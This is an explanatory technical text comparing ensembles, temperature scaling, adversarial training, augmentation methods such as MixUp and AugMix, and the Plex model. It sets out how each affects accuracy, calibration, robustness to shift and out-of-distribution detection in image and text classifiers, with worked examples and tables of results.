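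The singular value ensemble depends on a good pretrained checkpoint. With random initial weights, its fixed directions contain nothing useful, and it did worse than every other method in the comparison. It may also preserve shortcuts from pretraining, since every member uses the same directions.

An experiment with the starting factors shows that more disagreement is not always better. On the flower task, members that started 1% away from the original factors had 94.8% accuracy and mutual information of 0.039. Starting them 10% away raised mutual information to 0.106 but cut accuracy to 76.3%. In the error formula, the members' mean error grew by more than their spread.

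LoRA ensembles, in which each member learns its own low-rank correction, were better still on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 88.2%, an ECE of 1.1% and an AUROC of 82.8%. Monte Carlo dropout was less accurate than a single model on all four image tasks. With eight BERT models, a full ensemble needed 700% more memory than one model, a LoRA ensemble about 10% more and a singular value ensemble 1% more. All three needed about eight times as much computation per prediction as one model, so LoRA and singular value ensembles save much more storage than running time.

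### How many members to train

Each extra member contributes less than the one before. Suppose every member's error has variance $v$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{M}$$

The first term is the variance that the members share, and adding members cannot remove it. The second term is the avoidable variance, which shrinks as $M$ grows. Two members remove half of it, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, going from one member to five cuts the total variance by 40%, but going from five to ten cuts it by only another 5% of the single-member variance.

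Experiments show a similar pattern. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles kept improving up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10, but that five gave most of the benefit. Turkoglu and colleagues varied the size of a singular value ensemble on the school science questions:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 83.2 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| ECE (%) | 12.1 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

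An ensemble of four models halved ECE and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Going from four models to 16 quadrupled the computation, raised accuracy by another 0.9 points and lowered ECE by another 2 points. On the easier flower task, four models were enough.

Three to five members are therefore a sensible starting point, and adding more is worthwhile mainly when errors have serious consequences and few predictions are needed. A camera-trap team that has already trained a model with three random seeds to measure random variation can average the three models' predictions without further training. If that average is barely better than a single model on images from unseen cameras, more seeds are unlikely to help much, and a model that uses a different pretrained checkpoint or training method would be a better fourth member.

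## Augmentation, adversarial training and calibration methods compared

A team that cannot run an ensemble can change how it trains a single network or correct the network's confidence after training. Most of these methods target one reliability property, and several make another worse. AugMix comes closest to improving several properties at once.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

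$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network gives "ocelot", "antelope" and "empty" logits of 4, 2 and 1. At temperature $T = 1$, the ordinary softmax, its confidence in "ocelot" is 0.84. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence falls to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Dividing the logits by any positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the prediction is still "ocelot". Accuracy therefore stays the same on both familiar and shifted photographs.

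Guo and colleagues chose $T$ by minimizing negative log-likelihood on held-out validation data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which transforms the logits with a full matrix and adds a constant for each label. With 100 labels, this required fitting 10,100 numbers on 5,000 validation images, and ECE rose to 25.5%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can hardly overfit, but it applies the same correction to every input. If a classifier is overconfident about rare cats and underconfident about common antelopes, any temperature that improves calibration for one group worsens it for the other. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tries to remove this limitation.

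Temperature scaling also assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and the larger logit always exceeds the smaller by 3, so its confidence is 0.95. If its accuracy on photographs from familiar cameras is 88%, a temperature of 1.5 reduces the difference to 2 and lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. If its accuracy on a new camera is only 70%, the scaled confidence is still 0.88, which is 18 percentage points too high. The new camera needs a temperature of about 3.5, but you need labelled photographs from that camera to find this value.

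An imperfect correction is often better than none. Ovadia and colleagues measured ECE on many shifted versions of each dataset, with these medians:

| Shifted data | No correction (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Ensemble of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling made the ad-click model slightly worse. More elaborate corrections are not necessarily safer, since three that Hekler and colleagues tried worsened EVA's calibration under severe corruption, as temperature scaling did.

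Temperature scaling can also affect OOD detection, because it can change which of two photographs has the higher confidence. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. At $T = 2$ these become 0.58 and 0.64, so the order reverses. Scaling doesn't change how photographs rank by maximum logit, so the AUROC of that score stays the same. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained 101-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Scaling raised AUROC for the maximum softmax probability by 0.6 to 1.3 points, not much more than the variation between runs.

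### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training image and teaches the network to label the changed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is its largest permitted size. The usual procedure approximates the worst change by taking several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss.

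Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs because some useful cues are easy to erase. A faint coat texture may help to distinguish two species of antelope, but an attacker can remove it with tiny changes to the pixels. A network trained to withstand the attack learns to ignore the texture, even in photographs that nobody has altered.

The networks that Krumpl and colleagues compared include a series with increasingly strong adversarial training. AUROC is an average over 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images:

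| Permitted change, $\epsilon$ | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 1.6 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 3.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 9.1 | 79.9 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 12.7 | 74.5 |

Mild adversarial training more than halved expected calibration error (ECE) but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Temperature scaling can lower ECE without reducing accuracy. Stronger adversarial training worsened ECE, accuracy and the separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. It also narrows the differences between logits, which may be why the two kinds of image become harder to distinguish.

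Robustness to adversarial attack poorly predicts other kinds of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 differently trained versions of one network on corrupted images, sketches, artistic renditions and other shifts. Accuracy was correlated across most of these tests, but accuracy under attack did not correlate with most of them. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, adversarially trained models were also slightly less accurate on changed domains.

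### Subgroup-aware training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a camera that contributes few photographs has little influence. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

If the average loss is 0.2 on every daytime camera and 0.9 on one night camera, training concentrates on the night camera until another camera has the highest loss. This is meant to make the network drop shortcuts that work at most sites but fail at the rest.

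Corso and colleagues found that such methods did not consistently improve robustness to shift. There are two plausible reasons. The objective covers only the groups in the training set, and a new camera may differ from all of them. A large network can also fit every training camera almost perfectly, and once every group's loss is close to zero, focusing on the worst group has little effect.

### Label smoothing

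Label smoothing changes the target that the network learns to match. With $K$ labels and a smoothing strength $s$, the target for label $k$ becomes

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-s)\,y_k + \frac{s}{K}$$

With ten labels and $s = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others. In ordinary training, raising the correct label's logit always lowers the loss. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when that logit exceeds the others by about 4.5, and any further confidence raises it.

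How much smoothing helps depends on how overconfident the network was. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer network on three datasets. Smoothing cut ECE from 9.2% to 4.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.5% to 3.8% on Tiny ImageNet, but raised it from 3.4% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also measured the effect of label smoothing under shift. Accuracy hardly changed, while the Brier score improved on all three shifted datasets, falling from 0.92 to 0.71 on corrupted CIFAR-100. But detection AUROC fell from 94.8% to 80.6% on SVHN and from 84.0% to 72.2% on CIFAR-10, probably because smoothing pulls the confidence of the clearest familiar images down towards one value, so they no longer stand out. AUROC rose by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, the only one of the three datasets where label smoothing improved both the Brier score and detection.

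### MixUp and CutMix

MixUp blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, and their labels, in the same random proportion $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% ocelot and 30% antelope gets a target of 0.7 for "ocelot" and 0.3 for "antelope". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and splits the label according to the area each image covers. Both methods continually generate new training images, which reduces overfitting and usually raises accuracy.

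MixUp improved calibration in one study and worsened it in another. It reduced ECE on all three datasets used by Xie and colleagues, for instance from 9.2% to 5.4% on CIFAR-100. Among the ImageNet networks compared by Krumpl and colleagues, it raised ECE from 3.6% to 20.4%, and CutMix raised it to 18.8%. Lower confidence could explain both results. A network trained on mixed images rarely sees a target of 1, so it learns to be less certain. That corrects a network that is overconfident after overfitting a small dataset, but it can make a network with little overconfidence far underconfident.

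Calibration also depends on how a developer uses the mixed images. RegMixup, which trains on ordinary images alongside the mixed ones, had an ECE of only 2.9% on ImageNet.

### Accuracy and detection in 56 networks

These ImageNet results come from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl and colleagues, January 2026), which tests the common assumption that a more accurate network is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Earlier studies had compared different architectures, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of architecture. All 56 networks in this study were ResNet-50s. One had the original training, 15 belonged to the adversarial series or its controls, 22 used augmentation, 7 had learned features by comparing images, 10 followed newer recipes that combine many techniques, and one kept its filters frozen at random values.

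None of the 21 detectors requires retraining the network. Two of the eight sets of unfamiliar images contained near-OOD objects, three contained far-OOD images, two contained handwritten digits and clothing, and one contained synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failure.

Among networks less accurate than the original, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Adversarially trained networks make up most of this group, so the trend may reflect the strength of the attacks more than accuracy itself. Above the original's 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, which is very weak. The losses from particular recipes were much larger than that figure suggests:

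| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 3.6 | 89.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 2.7 | 89.5 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 1.5 | 88.1 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 2.2 | 87.3 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Recipe D from the timm library | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| Recipe A1h from the timm library | 80.2 | 43.8 | 75.7 |
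| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |

Only AutoAugment and AugMix had a higher average AUROC for OOD detection than the original network. TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and an average of the weights over training, had the highest accuracy of all 56 but the second-lowest AUROC. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the same recipe gave the best accuracy of their 48 networks on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. A recipe can thus improve accuracy on hard images while badly damaging OOD detection.

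TorchVision 2's calibration error is easier to repair. Overconfidence can add no more to a network's ECE than its error rate. TorchVision 2 has an error rate of 19%, so at least 22 of its 41 points of ECE must come from underconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct much of this underconfidence on images like those it was trained on.

To explain the losses in detection, Krumpl and colleagues compared the embeddings of four networks. The last two rows below give the share of unfamiliar iNaturalist photographs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images:

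| | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of embeddings, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Accepted by the maximum logit score (%) | 30.6 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Accepted by ReAct (%) | 16.8 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 88.6 |

As the embeddings become more tightly packed, familiar and unfamiliar images get more similar logits. ReAct's performance drops most because it caps unusually high activations, the outputs of individual units in the network. Capping relies on a distinctive pattern of activations that unfamiliar images produce with the original training, and the newer recipes change that pattern. Detectors based on distances or on correlations between features, such as KNN and GRAM, were less affected. Compression doesn't fully explain these results, because the effective number of dimensions in the embeddings fell with MixUp and CutMix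 but doubled with TorchVision 2.

The best detector depends on the network. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. SCALE, another method that adjusts activations, had the best average rank, but it worked best with the original training and its results varied a lot with other recipes. With those recipes, GRAM averaged only 1.7 points below its result with the original training.

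Detectors also differ in how they treat difficult familiar photographs. The maximum softmax probability separated correctly labelled familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but this fell to 67.7% when the familiar images were misclassified. GRAM scored 89.7% in both cases. For a camera-trap team with many blurred night photographs, a detector like GRAM would wrongly flag fewer of them as unfamiliar.

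ECE does not predict detection performance either. Its rank correlation with AUROC was −0.17 overall, mainly because of the adversarially trained networks, and was not significant among the networks trained with augmentation. Recipe D was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its AUROC was more than 5 points lower.

Each recipe has only one network, so a difference of a point or less may be due to the random seed. Four vision transformers gave similar results, which is some evidence that the findings extend beyond ResNet-50.

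### AugMix and PixMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies several random chains of changes to an image $x$, such as a rotation followed by a shift in colour. It averages the results with random weights $w_i$ and blends that average with the original image:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is one chain of changes and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the original and two such blends, and the loss penalizes disagreement among the three predictions, using the same formula as the mutual information of an ensemble. AugMix therefore trains one network to give consistent predictions for an ocelot seen in different conditions.

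MixUp blends a photograph of an ocelot with one of another animal, whereas AugMix makes each image from a single photograph. The AugMix target stays at 1 for "ocelot", so the labels don't train the network to be unsure. This probably explains much of the gap in ECE between AugMix and MixUp.

On ImageNet, AugMix raised accuracy by 1.4 points and nearly halved ECE. AUROC rose by 0.7 points, which is too little to count as a gain when the result comes from only one network. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since this network trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual number. The evidence on shift comes from Corso and colleagues. Their best augmented models, trained with AugMix or RandAugment, improved on every property on camera traps. AugMix plausibly meets the test for a joint improvement, because it raised shift robustness and calibration without harming detection, but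 the results come from different networks and tasks. Adding DeepAugment, which alters images by disturbing an image-processing network, gave lower accuracy, a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than AugMix alone, so more augmentation is not always better.

PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures, which have no label, so the target again stays at 1. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a way to "comprehensively improve safety measures". The later ImageNet test supports this for calibration but not for OOD detection. With 90 epochs of training, PixMix cut ECE by more than half, but AUROC was 1.0 point lower than the original network's. Doubling the training time raised accuracy, worsened ECE slightly and widened the AUROC loss to 1.8 points. This decline is modest and is an average over many detectors, so a team that wants PixMix for other reasons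 could look for a detector that works well with it.

### Two calibration methods from October 2026

Xie and colleagues start from the observation that ECE often reaches its lowest point early in training and then rises, while accuracy improves only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early network and uses it as a reference during full training:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{EPR}} + \beta L_{\text{PSR}}$$

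$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. $L_{\text{EPR}}$ penalizes predictions that move away from those of the early network, so a prediction that was ambiguous early in training cannot easily become certain later. For $L_{\text{PSR}}$, the method averages the early embeddings of each class and turns an image's similarity to those averages into a second set of target probabilities.

On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 9.2% to 1.3% and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. ECE was 6.2% when the reference was a later, more accurate network, so most of the reduction in ECE depends on choosing an early one. The main comparison does not include temperature scaling, although Guo and colleagues reached similar ECE with it on other networks.

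OOD detection improved by an average of only 1.3 points of AUROC over four pairs of datasets, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, four rival calibration methods each cut ECE from 5.5% to about 2% or less, but their AUROC was 1.3 to 4.1 points below that of the untreated network.

The calibration gains also carried over to shifted data. On corrupted images, EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most rivals at every level of corruption. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model, on easy school science questions and tested it on three other sets. On harder science questions, ECE fell from 18.3% to 9.3%, but accuracy also fell by 2.2 points. On commonsense questions, ECE fell from 25.4% to 12.5%.

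Kalampalikis and colleagues train the correction together with the network, which removes the need for separate calibration data. In the simplest version of their method, COG-FC, the final layer itself serves as the correction and learns more slowly than the other layers. This may work because fast growth of the final weights inflates the logits, an effect that Tomihari and Sato observed in linear probing. Each cell gives the standard network first:

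| Dataset | Familiar accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted Brier score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8 → 95.8 | 47.0 → 45.8 | 0.94 → 0.80 | 94.8 → 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 → 89.9 | 74.3 → 68.8 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 84.0 → 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0 → 70.5 | 45.9 → 44.1 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 71.9 → 68.5 |

Accuracy under shift fell on all three datasets, even on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on familiar data rose by more than 5 points. The drop on CIFAR-10 is large enough to fail the test for a joint improvement. The gain on familiar CIFAR-100 data may be partly due to a weak baseline, since Xie and colleagues reached 76.8% with a smaller standard network. The paper recommends COG-FC as a default for calibration, but a team that expects new cameras would do better to start with temperature scaling, which cannot reduce accuracy.

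### The methods side by side

In the table, shift robustness means either accuracy on shifted data or that accuracy divided by ID accuracy. A dash means that these studies give no clear result for that method and property.

| Method | ID accuracy | Shift robustness | Calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No effect (Guo and colleagues) | No effect (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Helps, less so under shift (Ovadia and colleagues) | No consistent effect (Kalampalikis and colleagues) |
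| Adversarial training | Harms (Krumpl and colleagues) | Harms slightly (Hesse and colleagues) | Helps if mild, harms if strong (Krumpl and colleagues) | Harms (Krumpl and colleagues) |
| Subgroup-aware training | No consistent effect (Corso and colleagues) | No consistent effect (Corso and colleagues) | No consistent effect (Corso and colleagues) | No consistent effect (Corso and colleagues) |
| Label smoothing | No consistent effect (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | No consistent effect (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Helps on two of three datasets (Xie and colleagues) | Harms on two of three datasets (Kalampalikis and colleagues) |
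| MixUp | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | No consistent effect in a language model (Xie and colleagues) | Helps on small datasets (Xie and colleagues), harms on ImageNet (Krumpl and colleagues) | Harms (Krumpl and colleagues) |
| CutMix | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | – | Harms (Krumpl and colleagues) | Harms on average (Krumpl and colleagues), helped with far-OOD images in one test (Li and colleagues) |
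| AugMix | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | Helps, tested together with RandAugment (Corso and colleagues) | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | No clear effect (Krumpl and colleagues) |
| PixMix | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | – | Helps (Krumpl and colleagues) | Harms slightly (Krumpl and colleagues) |
| EUA-Cal | No loss on images (Xie and colleagues) | No consistent effect in a language model (Xie and colleagues) | Helps, also under shift (Xie and colleagues) | Helps slightly (Xie and colleagues) |
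| COG-FC | Helps on one of three datasets (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Harms (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Helps on familiar data (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Helps on two of three datasets (Kalampalikis and colleagues) |

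## Combining pretraining, ensembling and calibration

Combining a large pretrained checkpoint, an ensemble and a calibration step usually works better than using any one of them alone, but the combined gain isn't simply the sum of the separate gains. The checkpoint matters most, an ensemble helps more if its members were pretrained separately, and the best time to calibrate depends on how much the new data will differ from the old.

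### The parts of Plex

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, wanted one model that would do well on many reliability tests without separate tuning for each. They used 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing on changed data, and ten types of task:

| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration; selective prediction (passing uncertain cases to a person); OOD detection; label uncertainty (matching the spread of answers when people disagree) |
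| Robust generalization | Accuracy on familiar data; on changed conditions; on subgroups that were rare or absent in training |
| Adaptation | Learning from a few examples per class; uncertainty after such learning; active learning (choosing which examples to label) |

The image version, ViT-Plex, comes in three sizes from 22 million to 325 million parameters. The text version, T5-Plex, ranges from 77 million to 880 million. Both start from large-scale pretraining. ViT-Plex used up to 4 billion web images from Google's private JFT collection, or the smaller ImageNet-21k dataset.

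To avoid the cost of a full ensemble, Plex uses a method that Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, designed so that the members share most of their weights:

$$W_i = W_0 \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

All members share the matrix $W_0$. Member $i$ has its own two vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is the shared weight times entry $a$ of $r_i$ and entry $b$ of $s_i$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each member adds 1,536 numbers instead of the 589,824 needed for a full matrix. To run the members together, the computer copies each batch of images once per member, so BatchEnsemble saves memory but not computation in the layers that use it. Tran and colleagues limit it to the last two blocks of the network. The large image model has 24 blocks, so three members would add about a sixth to its computation.

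Plex also replaces the final layer. T5-Plex uses a Gaussian process layer, which becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. It turns an embedding into a list of random features $\phi(x)$, and the variance of its output is

$$\text{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top (I + \Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the training examples. With a single feature, the arithmetic is easy. If the feature equals 1 for a new input and also for 99 training examples, the variance is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If it was 0 for every training example, the variance is 1, and the model should be much less confident.

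ViT-Plex uses a heteroscedastic layer for ambiguous labels. For each image, the layer predicts a distribution over the logits, including how they vary together. If a blurred photo could show an ocelot or a margay but not an antelope, the layer can learn to spread its probability over the two cats.

### Where the gains came from

To see what more pretraining images add, Tran and colleagues compared 300 million with 4 billion. They measured accuracy on ImageNet after the model had learned from ten labelled images per class:

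| Pretraining steps | 300 million images (%) | 4 billion images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| 2 million | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| 4 million | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| 8 million | 73.0 | – |

Each step used 4,096 images, so 2 million steps made about 27 passes through the smaller collection but only two through the larger one. Accuracy stopped rising with the smaller collection because the model learned little more from repeated images. Still, using thirteen times as many images raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and this comparison measured only accuracy.

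Moving up one model size takes about four times the computation, roughly the same as running an ensemble of four smaller models. The single larger model tended to do better than the ensemble, both in ImageNet accuracy and in the average over all reliability tests. Abe and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about ensembles of smaller networks.

The team also tested which components the model needs during pretraining. The new final layers worked about as well when added only for fine-tuning, but BatchEnsemble did better on ImageNet when the model had it from the start. In OOD detection between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, adding BatchEnsemble only at fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 92.9% to 92.4%, while using it throughout raised the AUROC to 94.0%.

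Full ensembles showed the same pattern. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average many image tests:

| Model | Robust generalization | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 91.41 | 92.83 |
| Four networks with separate pretraining | 91.99 | 93.44 |

Ensembles fine-tuned from one shared checkpoint kept about a third of the gain in robust generalization and a sixth of the gain in uncertainty estimation. This fits the earlier evidence that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint make similar mistakes. Most teams can't pretrain four large networks, but they can download several public checkpoints, which may supply some of the missing variety.

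BatchEnsemble can help even when it is added only at fine-tuning. T5-Plex started from ordinary T5 checkpoints, which lacked BatchEnsemble, because computing power was limited. Adding BatchEnsemble at fine-tuning raised the AUROC for detecting requests that a chatbot didn't support, but that resembled ones it did, from 87.7% to 90.9%. Adding the Gaussian process layer as well lowered it to 89.0%, so combining two methods that each help can work less well than using the better one alone.

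### Where Plex helped and where it didn't

On familiar images, the same network without Plex's extra parts already had an ECE below 2.5%, and Plex roughly halved it. Plex also lowered ECE on changed images and raised accuracy on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and new photographs of ImageNet classes.

The gains in OOD detection depend on the detection score. Plex used the maximum softmax probability by default, but the team also tried others. Each cell gives AUROC in percent:

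| Score | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: plain network | Plex | ImageNet against Places365: plain network | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 92.9 | 95.4 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Entropy | 94.4 | 96.9 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Maximum logit | 95.3 | 95.4 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.2 | 98.4 | – | – |

On the CIFAR task, changing the score for the plain network improved OOD detection more than adding all of Plex's parts and keeping the default score. On ImageNet, the plain network with the maximum logit did better than Plex with any score in the table. Plex's figures for the maximum logit and maximum softmax are identical, probably because combining the members' probabilities discards the overall size of the logits. Plex plausibly passes the test for a joint improvement on ImageNet with the default score, but it fails with the maximum logit because OOD detection drops by almost 5 points.

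Medical images were another partial exception. One task was to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retinal scans, with training images from the United States and shifted images from India, taken with different equipment:

| Model | Familiar accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network trained from scratch | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| Best ensemble trained from scratch | 91.6 | 87.6 |
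| Large network pretrained on JFT | 88.7 | 85.5 |
| Plex pretrained on JFT | 90.0 | 88.8 |

Plex had the highest accuracy on the Indian scans but lost to networks trained from scratch on the American ones. JFT pretraining without the extra parts was worse on both. Tran and colleagues suspect that retinal scans look too different from web images for the pretraining to help much. They also found that, on the Indian scans, withholding more of a model's least certain diagnoses did not steadily raise accuracy on the rest. Past a certain point, the models were too sure of their mistakes and not sure enough of their correct answers. A hospital that sent uncertain scans to a doctor would need to check for this.

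No single method was best on every text task either. Monte Carlo dropout did better than T5-Plex at detecting toxic comments, a task where only about a tenth of the examples are toxic.

### Why studies disagree about whether the properties rise together

Corso and colleagues described their five reliability properties as largely independent, but Tran and colleagues found that most measures improved together. In the table below, a correlation of −1 would mean that a lower training loss always goes with a higher score, in exact proportion:

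| Training loss on | Overall score | Robust generalization | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT, in pretraining | −0.977 | −0.973 | −0.762 | −0.982 |
| ImageNet, in fine-tuning | −0.566 | −0.957 | 0.038 | 0.440 |

Pretraining loss accounts for about 95% of the variation in the overall score but only 58% of the variation in the uncertainty score, based on squared correlations. Results on the separate tests explain much of the difference. OOD detection followed the loss on held-out pretraining images almost perfectly, with an absolute correlation of 0.99. Calibration was the exception, since neither ECE nor a related measure followed the loss closely. The loss from fine-tuning on ImageNet barely predicted the uncertainty score.

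The two studies disagree mainly because they compared different models in different ways. Plex varied scale, which affects almost everything at once, within one family of networks. Corso and colleagues pooled models from many training methods and removed each group's average before computing correlations. Suppose differences in scale make shifted accuracy and AUROC vary together with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all other influences add independent variation to each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is then 25/26, or 0.96, across all the models, but zero among models of the same size.

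The two studies also score models differently. Corso and colleagues divided shifted accuracy by ID accuracy, which removes much of the benefit of being a better model in general. Plex counted accuracy directly, and its overall image score is an unweighted average of 139 measures, many of which reward accuracy. Calibration enters as 100 minus ECE, so halving an ECE of 2% adds only one point to that measure. A high correlation with the overall score is therefore partly due to accuracy.

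A large checkpoint will probably have better accuracy, accuracy under distribution shift and OOD detection than a small one from the same family. These properties may not improve together across checkpoints of similar size with different training recipes. Krumpl and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and found almost no relation between accuracy and OOD detection among the more accurate ones. Calibration needs to be measured separately in both cases.

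### Pretraining and ensembling under real shifts

Plex tested calibration under shift mostly on variants of CIFAR and ImageNet. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), covers more practical settings. The team trained 420 models on eight tasks, including camera traps, tumour slides, mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The shifts came from new places, patients, scanners and staining procedures, and from changes in the kind of image, such as from photographs to sketches.

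They trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large pretrained networks meant for many tasks. These included CLIP, DINOv2 and, for the medical tasks, BioMedCLIP. They then combined five training methods with ten methods for correcting confidence after training.

The fine-tuned models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the team used. Size did not explain the difference, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. This is more direct evidence for pretraining than most earlier comparisons, because it covers natural shifts and separates the effect of pretraining from that of size.

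Ensembles of three randomly chosen models also had lower calibration error than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned models did best. Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure OOD detection, so their study supports the combination for calibration but doesn't by itself show that it improves both properties.

They also tested whether special training losses help. For models trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterward, label smoothing combined with a penalty on overly certain predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no special loss was consistently better than the ordinary one. A developer who plans to recalibrate can therefore skip label smoothing, which can harm OOD detection.

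### Calibrating before or after averaging

With an ensemble, the developer can fit a temperature for each member and then average their outputs, or average first and fit one temperature to the result. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating the members first consistently gave lower ECE on shifted data. Calibrating after averaging gave lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks, though not in the camera trap task.

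Averaging lowers confidence, which explains the trade-off. In the invented example below, the members are well calibrated on familiar cameras before averaging, and the move to new cameras lowers accuracy more than confidence:

| | Familiar cameras (%) | New cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's accuracy | 84 | 70 |
| Confidence if each member is calibrated first | 77 | 73 |
| Confidence if the average is calibrated afterwards | 84 | 80 |

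Calibrating before ensembling leaves the ensemble 7 points underconfident on familiar cameras and 3 points overconfident on new ones. Calibrating afterwards removes the underconfidence on familiar cameras but increases the overconfidence on new ones to 10 points. Calibrating first therefore helps when accuracy is about to fall, because the added underconfidence offsets some of the resulting overconfidence, but it makes calibration worse otherwise.

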